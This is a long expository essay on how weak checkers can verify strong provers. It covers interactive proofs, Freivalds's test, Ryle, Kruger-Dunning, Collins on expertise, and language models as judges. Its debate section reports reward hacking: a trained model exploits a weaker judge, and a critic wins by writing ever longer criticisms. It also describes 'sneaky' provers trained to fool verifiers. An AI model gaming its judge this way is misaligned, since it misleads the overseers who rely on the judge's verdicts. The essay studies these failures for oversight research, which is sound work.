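IP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have interactive proofs. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, results in 1987 suggested that such proofs might not be much more powerful than ordinary ones. On 13 December 1989, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed how a prover can convince a verifier of the number of solutions to a logical formula. Thirteen days later, Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, a class that includes the problem of recognising won positions in Hex.

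Their method turns logic into arithmetic. Write 1 for a guest who comes and 0 for one who stays away. Replace "or" with addition, "and" with multiplication, and "not A" with 1 − A. The host's three conditions become

F = (A + B) × (1 − A + C) × (2 − B − C).

F is 0 for any guest list that breaks a condition. It is 1 for the two acceptable lists (Ann with Cal, and Ben alone), so its total over all eight lists is 2.

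Suppose the prover tells the host that the total is 2, and she wants to confirm this without adding up every list. She first asks him to add up the lists with A left as an unknown. If he is honest, he replies 1 + 4A − 4A². This equals 1 when A is 0 and 1 when A is 1, and these add up to 2, as he claimed.

She then picks a random number for A, say 10. This makes no sense as a guest, but the arithmetic still works, and his formula gives −359. He has to justify this number with another formula, this time in B, for the total over Cal's two possibilities. The correct formula is 17B² + 144B − 260, which is −260 when B is 0 and −99 when B is 1, and these add up to −359. She picks a random B, say 3, for which the formula gives 325. Only Cal is left, so she puts A = 10 and B = 3 into F, adds up its values for C = 0 and C = 1, and gets 117 + 208 = 325.

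To claim a total of 3, the prover would have needed a false formula at the start, because the true one gives 2. Two different formulas with no power higher than A² agree for at most two values of A. If the host picks A at random from a billion numbers, the false formula has at most two chances in a billion of matching the true one and letting the lie through at that step. Otherwise the prover must justify a false number, which requires another false formula, and so on until the host does the final calculation herself. With 300 guests there are 300 unknowns to deal with, and nobody has to go through the lists.

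Shamir's theorem extends this to games. The verifier still adds for each "there is", but multiplies for each "for every", with some extra steps to keep the formulas short. In the game where Ben chooses after the host has decided about Ann, the result is 0 because Ben can always stop Ann from winning. A nonzero result would mean that she could force a win.

A strong program could convince a weak Hex player that a position is won in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the board. The player would respond with random numbers instead of Hex moves. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, find it surprising that a questioner who tosses coins can do as much as a clever opponent in a game.

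The weak player would learn that she could win but not how. To find a winning move, she could ask the program about the position after each of her legal moves, since looking one move ahead is enough in Hex. She would still play no better without the program.

IP = PSPACE guarantees a suitable prover only in principle. No known computer could do the prover's calculations for an arbitrary position on a large board. A prover who is too weak will fail to convince the verifier of a true claim, which wastes her time but doesn't mislead her.

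### Questioning two provers

A single prover probably can't convince a weak player that a position in generalised chess without the fifty-move rule is won, because recognising such positions is EXPTIME-complete and most theorists doubt that EXPTIME equals PSPACE. Two provers can do more if they can't communicate while she questions them, because she can compare their answers, as police do with suspects in separate rooms. The class of problems with proofs of this kind, MIP, equals NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have certificates of at most exponential length. NEXP includes EXPTIME, so two provers could convince her that the position is won.

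The provers can also share entangled quantum particles. Measurements on these particles agree in ways that no plan made in advance could reproduce, although the provers can't use them to send messages. The verifier is still an ordinary computer that can make random choices. Entanglement might help dishonest provers coordinate their lies, making the verifier less able to check their claims.

Ji and colleagues (2020) proved that shared quantum entanglement lets honest provers establish any confirmable claim. Their paper is named after the result, MIP* = RE, where RE is the class of confirmable problems. A computer can therefore turn any program into a short list of possible questions for two provers. If the program eventually stops, the provers can pass with a probability arbitrarily close to 1, but if it never stops, they pass less than half the time, whatever they do. Repeating the test makes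 the chance of an error arbitrarily small.

So a verifier could confirm that a program stops without running it, even if the program would run for longer than the age of the universe. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021), a guide to the result and its consequences in mathematics, calls this "an amazing fact". Before the proof, RE was only an upper limit on what such provers could establish, and it seemed far too high to be the exact limit.

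These provers are impractical because they would need both to know that the program stops and to share enough entanglement to answer the questions. No computer can calculate in advance how much entanglement is enough. If it could, it could also calculate the provers' best chance of passing, and so solve the halting problem.

The theorem also gives no way to confirm that a program never stops. In a second mathematical model of entanglement, the provers can in effect share an infinite system. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) reports a proof that such provers can establish exactly the claims whose opposites are confirmable, including "this program never stops". The result is about idealised provers and doesn't give an ordinary computer a way to confirm such claims.

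### Spot checks that work

Some checks need no prover at all, only an answer and a few coin tosses. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the usual way of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications of numbers. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to test whether a product is right. For example, someone claims that

| First matrix | Second matrix | Claimed product |
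|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 51 |

The last number should be 50. A checker can test the claim by tossing a coin for each column and writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If both coins land heads, the list is (1, 1). Multiplying the second matrix by this list adds up each row, giving (11, 15). Multiplying the first matrix by (11, 15) gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The rows of the claimed product should have the same totals, but they add up to 41 and 94, so the product is wrong.

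The test exposes this mistake when the second coin lands heads, and misses it otherwise because it then ignores the second column. In general, if a column contains a wrong number, changing only that column's coin changes the discrepancy in the row containing that number, so at least one of the two results reveals the mistake. Each test therefore catches any wrong product at least half the time, and the probability that 20 tests all miss it is below one in a million.

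If *n* = 10,000, 20 tests take at most about six billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for computing the product the usual way. The checker has to do her own small sums correctly. She also has to toss the coins after receiving the product, or a cheat could put his mistakes where they would cancel out.

This is an example of a program checker, an idea Blum and Kannan developed for computing in general in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A checker tests one answer from a program and may run the program on other inputs to do so. If the program is always right, the checker accepts the answer. If the answer is wrong, the checker almost certainly reports a fault, whatever the program outputs on other inputs.

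*Interactive Proofs*, a set of lecture slides, describes a vendor selling a computer that tells whether two networks differ. The vendor insists that it always works, but the customer only cares whether it is right about her networks. If the computer reports that they differ, she can use the coin test with the computer as the prover, asking it whether each shuffled copy differs from the first network.

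If the machine's answer is that the two networks have the same structure, she can use it to find the relabelling. She attaches a matching tag to one point in each network and uses the machine to test whether the networks still have the same structure. If the answer is no, she tries the tag on another point in the second network. Once she has paired one point, she goes on to the next with a different tag. When every point is paired, she checks for herself that the lines match. If the machine's answers contradict each other, she knows it is faulty.

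A checker like this avoids one of the problems with testing software, because the customer can check each answer when she gets it and doesn't need to show that the machine works on every pair of networks. But she learns nothing about the answers she didn't check, and some problems have no known checker that is faster than solving them.

### The program that no proof can reach

Suppose a formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and a machine can check its proofs. Then there is at least one program that never stops but that the system can't prove never stops. If the system had a proof for every program that never stops, a machine could confirm that any such program never stops by searching through the proofs, but no machine can confirm this for every such program.

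ZFC is the standard list of axioms for set theory, and nearly all of mathematics can be based on it. We can write a program that goes through every proof in ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this program never stops. Proving in ZFC that it never stops would also prove in ZFC that ZFC is consistent. But according to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the program never stops.

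The program needn't be very large. Yedidia and Aaronson's 2016 paper *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* describes a Turing machine with 7,910 states, which are roughly the lines of its instructions. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that this machine runs forever. The machine works indirectly, through other mathematics. Aaronson's *Three announcements* reports a machine by Stefan O'Rear that looks for contradictions in ZFC directly and has only 1,919 states.

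The bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* lists a series of smaller machines for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The record was 432 states in August 2025, then fell four times in ten days in October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. People used ChatGPT to help find two of these machines, and AI models helped write formal proofs for the last three. According to an earlier copy of the wiki, only the records with a linked formal proof are known to have one, and the original machine relies on a theorem whose proof was never published.

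A program like this can be part of a game. If the players in *Magic: The Gathering* used their cards to build the machine that looks for contradictions in ZFC, the first player would win only if the machine found one. If ZFC is consistent, she will never win, but nobody can prove in ZFC that she will never win.

If we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent", the larger system easily proves that the original program never stops. But it can't prove the same about a program that looks for contradictions in the larger system itself. Most mathematicians are confident that both programs run forever, partly because people have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. That is good evidence, but not the kind of guarantee we had with the odd numbers or the shuffled networks. A machine that accepts only what its axioms prove can never confirm that a search for contradictions in those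 axioms will run forever.

### Debates between AI models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system, decides which answer is right. As with Leike's proposal for AI critics, the hope is that the judge can recognise flaws that someone else points out.

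This clearly works in some cases. If two perfect players disagree about whether White can force a win from a chess position, they can play it out, with the one who says yes as White. The judge then only has to recognise checkmate, not a won position. But this relies on both sides playing well, because if the player who is right makes a mistake, the judge will reach the wrong answer. In the test with shuffled networks, by contrast, a cheat has at most an even chance of passing each round, however well he plays and however little help the verifier has.

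In a verbal debate, unlike in chess, a dishonest debater can make a long argument containing a mistake that an honest opponent can't find. Theorists have designed forms of debate to reduce this problem, but these designs depend on assumptions that may not hold for real AI systems.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recall that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The advantage shrank when the judges could read it too, so some of the benefit probably came from quotations rather than better checking.

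They ran their own experiments on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The judge mainly became better at rejecting wrong answers, because the critic could point to something specific, such as an input that made the program fail.

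In the other two combinations, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked answers much less often when there was a critic. They tended to report the disagreement instead of investigating it. Letting the models reply to each other had no measurable effect in any combination. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a critic would help little if it is no more accurate than the judge.

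Human judges may benefit more from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

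Tossing a coin would have been right half the time, so an accuracy of 57.6% is not very impressive in itself. The researchers had deliberately included about as many judges who started with false beliefs about the subject as judges who started with true ones. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. Repeating the test with the shuffled networks makes an error less likely because each coin toss is independent, but ten copies of a model may all fall for the same bad argument.

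Debate can also be part of training. A model rewarded for answers that a weaker judge accepts may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. When they added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up.

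The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training with the answers. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems by itself, so with or without the critic, it helped train a model that was more accurate than the judge.

But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time, whether or not the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though the limit may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They think fooling the judge is probably the normal result of this kind of training unless someone restricts the players. Elasky and colleagues also mention a 2025 comparison of four ways to supervise stronger systems.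 Debate did best for a given difference in strength, but all four became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Writing solutions that a weaker model can check

An alternative to debate is to train a model to explain its answers in a way that a weaker model can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) borrowed the two requirements of an interactive proof: a helpful prover's solutions should be correct and convince the verifier, and no "sneaky" prover of the same kind should be able to make the verifier accept a wrong answer. They trained one model to play both provers and trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

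The resulting model answered 60% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it, keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after the rewriting. A single model, which they trained using much the same method as Kirchner and colleagues, got 22.3% right.

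Kim and Lee used small, fairly old models. The rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better organised, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to check. The rewriting also preserves wrong answers, as intended, so the verifier has to reject them. Ideal training would in theory produce a verifier that accepts every correct rewritten solution and no wrong one, but in practice the verifier learns to resist the tricks that the sneaky model finds during training. The sneaky model took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round, which suggests that the verifier had improved, but a stronger sneaky model might use a trick that neither model had encountered.

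### Catching a stronger player in a contradiction

Even without a second expert or an explanation, a weak checker can ask a strong player related questions and look for answers that can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found a chess engine that gave opposite ratings to equivalent positions. For instance, once neither side can castle, swapping the left and right sides of the board doesn't change who is winning. If an engine rates White as winning in one version and losing in the other, a beginner can see that it has made a mistake without knowing which rating is wrong.

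Looking for contradictions also works where there is no agreed right answer. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which can't happen to a record. An AI system that made bail decisions released one defendant only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his record.

Passing such tests is much weaker evidence. An engine that rated every position as a draw would never contradict itself when someone swapped the sides of the board. A stricter test would use the two rules of backward induction to check whether the engine's rating of a position fits its ratings of the positions one move later.

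In a finite game without draws or repeated positions, an engine that obeyed both rules everywhere and was right about every finished game would be right about every position. Someone could therefore certify the engine without being good at the game, but only by testing every position. A computer could do this for Connect Four, though the two rules would need a small change to allow for draws. It could not test every position in chess, and an engine that has passed a million such tests may still be wrong about the next position.

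## Must a person be able to do a thing in order to judge it?

A beginner can catch a chess engine in a contradiction without understanding any of its moves. Telling a clever move from a stupid one is harder, and the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) thought that only someone who can play chess, at least a little, can do it. In *The Concept of Mind*, he describes two spectators who see the same moves, but only the one who can play can tell whether the players are doing well.

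### Ryle's argument

One explanation is that the first spectator works out what is going on in the players' minds, much as someone who sees a railway signal move infers that a signalman has pulled a lever. Ryle objects that anyone can go into a signal box and see how the levers work the signals, whereas on this theory nobody can look into a player's mind to find the connection. But people do follow chess games, so they must do it some other way.

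Ryle's own explanation is that the spectator and the player use the same knowledge. The player watches for mistakes and lucky chances in her own game, and the spectator watches for them by the same standards. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses this knowledge when she ties one, corrects a pupil or works out why a knot has slipped. So Ryle calls the capacity to appreciate a performance "one in type with the capacity to execute it". He says that a critic of prose must know how to write, and a critic of embroidery must know how to sew.

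He adds two provisos. One is that a good judge may be unable to explain her judgements. A young sailor, for example, can spot bad knots and tie complicated ones without being able to say how to tie them.

More importantly, judging takes less competence than performing. "It does not take genius to recognise genius", and a good drama critic may be a mediocre actor. If pupils had to be as good as their teachers to follow a lesson, nobody could learn anything. An ordinary chess player can partly follow a champion's strategy, and with enough study he may completely understand some of the champion's past games. But he can't fully predict how the champion will play the next one.

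This leaves the fairly modest claim that judging and performing require the same kind of knowledge. Someone with none of it can't judge at all, but a person may have enough to judge and too little to perform well.

Critics who write badly are consistent with this claim, because they can at least write. Ryle himself mentions some who laid down admirable principles of style in dreadful prose. A harder case is a woman who never learned to write but has listened to novels all her life and can tell a good one from a dull one. Ryle could reply that she knows how to talk and tell stories, which is a large part of a novelist's skill. But if any related ability counts as "some competence", it is hard to imagine a case that would prove him wrong.

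A chess umpire who knows only the rules can confirm checkmate. She can also play legal moves, so she has some trivial competence at the game. A tennis line judge can see that a ball was out even if she has never held a racket. But both are only checking a result, and Ryle was writing about appreciating how well somebody plays. Knowing the rules isn't enough to judge whether a legal move or stroke was good. In chess, judging that is closer to recognising a won position, and a player who could always recognise one would hardly need any other skill.

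### When weak performers do the marking

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argue that in many areas, people need the same skills to do good work as they do to recognise it, whether the work is their own or somebody else's. For example, if you don't know a rule of grammar, you may break it when you write and then miss the mistake when you reread the sentence.

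They gave Cornell undergraduates four kinds of test and asked them to estimate their percentile rank among other students, where 50 is average. The table shows the results for the quarter of students who did worst.

| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile of bottom quarter | Their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating jokes | 65 | 12 | 58 |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 62 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 |
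| Card problems | 140 | 13 | 53 |

For the jokes, a student did well if her ratings agreed with those of professional comedians.

A few weeks after the grammar test, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back to mark five other students' tests. On average, the weaker students' marks were off by about 3.5 points out of 20 per test, and the stronger students' by about 1.8. The average correlation between the marks and the true scores was 0.37 for the weaker students and 0.66 for the stronger ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. So the weaker students could tell good tests from bad ones to some extent, but not very well.

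All of them then looked at their own tests again. The weaker students had just seen better answers than theirs but did not lower their estimates of how they had done. The stronger students raised theirs, apparently because they had assumed everyone else found the test easy too.

The card problems show how the same knowledge can be used both to solve a problem and to judge an answer. A student sees four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. She doesn't need to turn over the 7, since the rule allows any letter there. A student who doesn't see this may choose A and 7, and will then mark A and 7 as correct.

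The bottom quarter of students solved an average of 0.3 of the ten problems but thought they had solved 5.5. Half the students then received about ten minutes' training in this kind of reasoning, and everyone reviewed their own answers and marked which they thought were right. In the bottom quarter, trained students judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for untrained students.

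That result is less impressive than it looks. These students had got almost every answer wrong, so they could have scored about 9.7 by marking every answer as wrong, and the training may only have made them less confident. But trained students in the top quarter, who had solved every problem, became more confident, so the training probably did help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Is the effect real?

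Critics have focused on the self-ratings. People's estimates of their own ability are only loosely related to their scores (the correlation was 0.39 in the joke study), so people with extreme scores tend to give less extreme estimates. This regression to the mean makes low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves, even if all of them have equal insight. Low scorers also have very little room to underestimate themselves.

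Kruger and Dunning expected this objection. They answered that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters wrong by similar amounts, but the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times as large.

In 2002 Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that regression could explain the pattern if most people also think they are better than average. Suppose every student guesses 65, whatever her score. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will overestimate by 52.5 points on average, and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, will underestimate by only 22.5. The weaker students look much less self-aware, although nobody in this example has any idea how she did.

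Fortune (2023) and Scientific American have also published the criticism that ranking students against each other makes the error look bigger. In the logic study, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly, when they had answered 9.6. The top quarter thought they had answered 14.0, when they had answered 16.9. So the weaker students were about 5 questions too high and the stronger ones about 3 too low, a much smaller difference than the difference in percentiles.

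Later work has not ended the argument. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared the measured and self-rated intelligence of 929 people, using methods meant to avoid these problems, and did not find that less intelligent people judged themselves less accurately. A year later, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths concluded from larger studies of grammar and logic that weak performers are worse at telling whether their answers are right. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, still asked whether the effect is real, and RIOT IQ (2026), a website about intelligence testing, lists questions that the replication debate hasn't settled.

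The marking exercise is better evidence than the self-ratings about how well people judge others, because a flattering view of yourself doesn't explain why you would mark somebody else's grammar badly. But only 36 students took part, and the grammar test was itself a test of judgement. Students had to decide whether an underlined phrase was correct or choose a better version from a list. They could then mark another student's test by comparing it with the answers they would have given, so anyone who did badly at first was likely to mark badly too. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about whether somebody who can't write a novel can recognise a good one.

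Kruger and Dunning expect performing and judging to go together where knowledge is most of what a person needs, as in grammar or logic. They don't claim that a person must always be able to do a thing in order to judge it. A basketball coach can understand the game very well without being able to dunk, and an art appraiser can judge calligraphy without a hand steady enough to produce it.

### Talking physics without doing it

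Even in physics, where knowledge seems to be most of what a person needs, someone can learn to discuss the work without being able to do it. The sociologist Harry Collins learned to discuss the detection of gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, with the physicists looking for them. "I can talk it, but I can't do it," he says in Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions*.

Collins first interviewed these physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent about ten years going to most of their conferences. He could not do their calculations, help build their instruments or contribute to their papers, but he could argue with them. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of a dispute from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long.

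Collins was defending the view that LIGO needed more research on noise, meaning disturbances that could hide a signal. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, and that the greater length of the new detectors would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the larger detectors would need to get enough light. It hadn't, so Collins asked whether adding it could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but thought this would be a technical nuisance and not a fundamental problem. Collins had found a reasonable question that most outsiders would not have known to ask, though he hadn't shown that Barish was wrong.

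Collins uses the term interactional expertise for fluency in the specialists' language, including the unwritten knowledge that they pick up from each other. People acquire it by spending a lot of time talking to specialists. It does not include being able to do the work, which he calls contributory expertise. He thinks interactional expertise is enough for sound technical judgements. He argues that managers of large projects depend on it, and so do the reviewers of scientific papers, who have rarely done exactly the kind of work they are reviewing.

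Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, describes a test of his fluency. A physicist set seven non-mathematical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was by Collins. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

That shows he could talk like a physicist, but not that he could judge physics. A second test, from 2015, covers both. Four groups answered eight new questions, and four sets of markers scored the answers (Collins 2016, *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*). The table shows average marks out of 32. The "informed" social scientists knew Collins's work on the subject, and the "other physicists" were astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the specialists.

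| Who answered | Marked by specialists | Marked by informed social scientists | Marked by ordinary social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave specialists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The ordinary social scientists gave everybody nearly the same mark, so they could not tell the specialists from people who knew little about the subject. Collins put the other three groups in the same order as the specialists did, with a clear gap between the specialists and the rest. He could judge the answers fairly well without being able to do the research.

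Collins also gave himself the highest mark, partly because of a question about why a future detector should go underground. He thought the main benefit was escaping small changes in gravity caused by moving air, and he marked the specialists down for saying something else. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that ripples in the ground caused by earthquakes and other vibrations mattered more. He had missed the change and become a worse judge because he was talking to physicists less.

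Only a few people took part in this test, and the questions suited Collins. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objected that a mathematical problem would have exposed Collins immediately. An experimental physicist in the field had assured the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than Collins would.

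Collins asked two physicists from another university to mark the 2015 answers. One gave the specialists clearly higher marks than everyone else, Collins included, while the other's marks were close to random. Evidently, being a physicist did not guarantee that someone could judge this subject well. But marking short answers in words is much easier than refereeing a paper full of calculations, so the reviewer may still be right about papers.

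Other experiments support the idea that people can learn a lot from talk alone. Collins and his colleagues asked blind people to answer questions as if they could see, and sighted people to answer as if they were blind. The blind participants passed 86% of the time and the sighted ones 13%. Collins expected this because blind people spend their lives talking to sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone who is blind.

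Collins could judge research that he couldn't do, which seems to contradict Ryle. But Ryle could reply that Collins had learned part of the physicists' skill, and that this was the part he needed for judging. Much of a physicist's work consists of discussing what could go wrong with an instrument and whether a result is convincing, and Collins could do that. He and Evans even think that fluency in a field's language makes up most of what its practising experts know. If this reply is right, a judge has to share some of the performer's knowledge but may never need to produce the thing she is judging.

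### Choosing an expert when you are not one

Hardly anyone can spend ten years with a group of specialists before deciding which of them to trust. John Wentworth, whose doubts about delegating research to AI systems came up earlier, discusses this problem in the blog posts *What Money Cannot Buy* and *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Perhaps somebody knows how to cure cancer in five years with a billion dollars. Jeff Bezos has the money, but he couldn't tell that person from thousands of others who wrongly claim to know, some of them sincerely.

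Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, deliberately infected his family with cowpox, a mild disease that protects people against smallpox. The king could easily have afforded this treatment. But even if he had heard of it, he would have had little reason to prefer it to the useless remedies on offer.

The usual advice, as Contessa (2022) describes it, is to check an expert's credentials, reputation and track record, and to get a second opinion if in doubt. A client who relies on credentials and reputation is mostly relying on other people's judgment of the expert. A medical degree is good evidence if the examiners know medicine, but astrologers can award diplomas too. A second opinion helps if the second expert is competent and independent of the first. But if the two disagree, the client has to choose between them, and the ordinary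 social scientists in Collins's test show that she may learn little from reading the experts' answers.

Experts often know whom to trust in their own field, and outsiders can miss this. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming new support for his earlier detections of gravitational waves. To an outsider it looked like a possible Nobel Prize discovery. When Collins asked physicists about it, he found that none of them had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility with them. A layperson can ask a reliable physicist about such a paper, but has to find one first if they don't already know one.

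Track records are more useful, because a client who can't judge a surgeon's technique can still count how many patients survive. But she has to allow for luck and for the difficulty of the cases. If a thousand people each predict ten coin tosses, about one will probably get all ten right. A surgeon who accepts only healthy patients may also have a better record than a more skilful one who takes the hardest cases. A controlled trial that assigns patients to treatments at random can deal with both problems, though it takes some expertise to run a trial properly and to recognise a badly run one.

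Contests can also replace expert judgement. If two people claim to be the better chess player, they can play a series of games, and a spectator who knows only the rules can count the wins. This works less well if the contest rewards a skill other than the one the client needs. The program that beat KataGo at Go lost to human amateurs, so its victories didn't show that it was a strong player. Likewise, the better speaker may win a public debate between two doctors.

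Sometimes the client can avoid choosing an expert by offering a prize for the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers one for P versus NP, so it doesn't have to guess who will solve the problem, although it will need people who can check the proof. A prize works best when success is easy to check, the competitors can afford to work without pay, and failed attempts do no harm. A prize wouldn't have helped Louis XV once he had smallpox, because he needed to choose a treatment before anyone could show him that it worked.

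## Do language models check answers better than they produce them?

Ryle's question is easier to study in language models than in people, because researchers can have one model answer thousands of questions and mark thousands of answers. Models often judge answers better than they produce them. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap, and its size depends on whose answers the model judges, whether it has a reference answer to compare with, and how researchers score the results.

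In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues argued that models can produce expert-looking work that they do not understand. Models often matched or beat people at producing such work, but did worse than people on tests of understanding it. These results compare models with people, and a model that judges worse than a person may still judge better than it produces.

### Keeping score

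Someone who knows no geography will rarely name the capital of France, but she can toss a coin to decide whether a given city is the capital and be right half the time. So if a model scores higher at judging answers than at producing them, that doesn't show that it knows more when it judges.

If users suggest a wrong answer one time in ten, a model that always answers yes will be right 90% of the time. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) therefore subtracts the score a model could get by always giving the more common answer, so in this example only the part above 90% counts. The choice of wrong answers also affects the score, because a model that is asked about France's capital can rule out "Banana" far more easily than "London".

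Mathematics gives another example of how much the scoring matters. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 problems from recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps from 200 solutions. They accepted 58% of the steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake.

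Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers. The published scores for one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. The table compares it with an imaginary checker that accepts everything.

| Way of scoring | Llama 3.3 70B | Accepting every step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all steps judged correctly | about 61% | 58% |
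| Average of the rates for right and wrong steps | 54% | 50% |
| Harmonic mean of the two rates, which is low if either rate is low | 18% | 0% |

GPT-5, the best checker, scored 87% on the average and 86% on the harmonic mean. The weaker checkers mostly failed as Llama did, by accepting nearly every step. They also tended to be worse at solving hard problems, which suggests that a checker needs some ability to solve them.

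### Models checking their own mathematics

Pandit and colleagues also had the three models that wrote the solutions check their own steps. They compared the share of steps a model got right with the share it judged correctly. On all but a few problems, the share it judged correctly was larger.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If six of a solution's ten steps are right, a checker that accepts every step will judge six correctly, which equals the solver's score. If it rejects one of the four wrong steps and accepts the rest, it will judge seven correctly and score higher than the solver. So the result suggests that the models could catch some of their own mistakes, but they may have missed most of them.

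Getting most steps right is also much easier than solving a problem. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

The results depended on whose work the models checked. All three caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than those of the two stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both found Gemini's mistakes the hardest to catch. Gemini accepted 93% of the right steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. *Variation in Verification* (2025) likewise found that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A model that seems good at checking weaker solvers' work may therefore do worse when it checks a better solver's.

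The undetected mistakes were often gaps in the reasoning. One of Gemini's solutions contained a general claim but a proof for only one value. The experts rejected this step, but a checker called Seed-OSS-36B accepted it.

Giving a checker longer to reason helped. For gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model, it raised the harmonic mean from 60% to 71%. A majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that one careful reading works better than many quick ones because a checker has to work through a proof one step at a time.

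### Marking questions that the marker cannot answer

The weaker students in Kruger and Dunning's grammar study were poor at marking, and something similar happens with language models. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions about business and finance, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200. Human experts marked the 1,200 answers, and so did five of the models.

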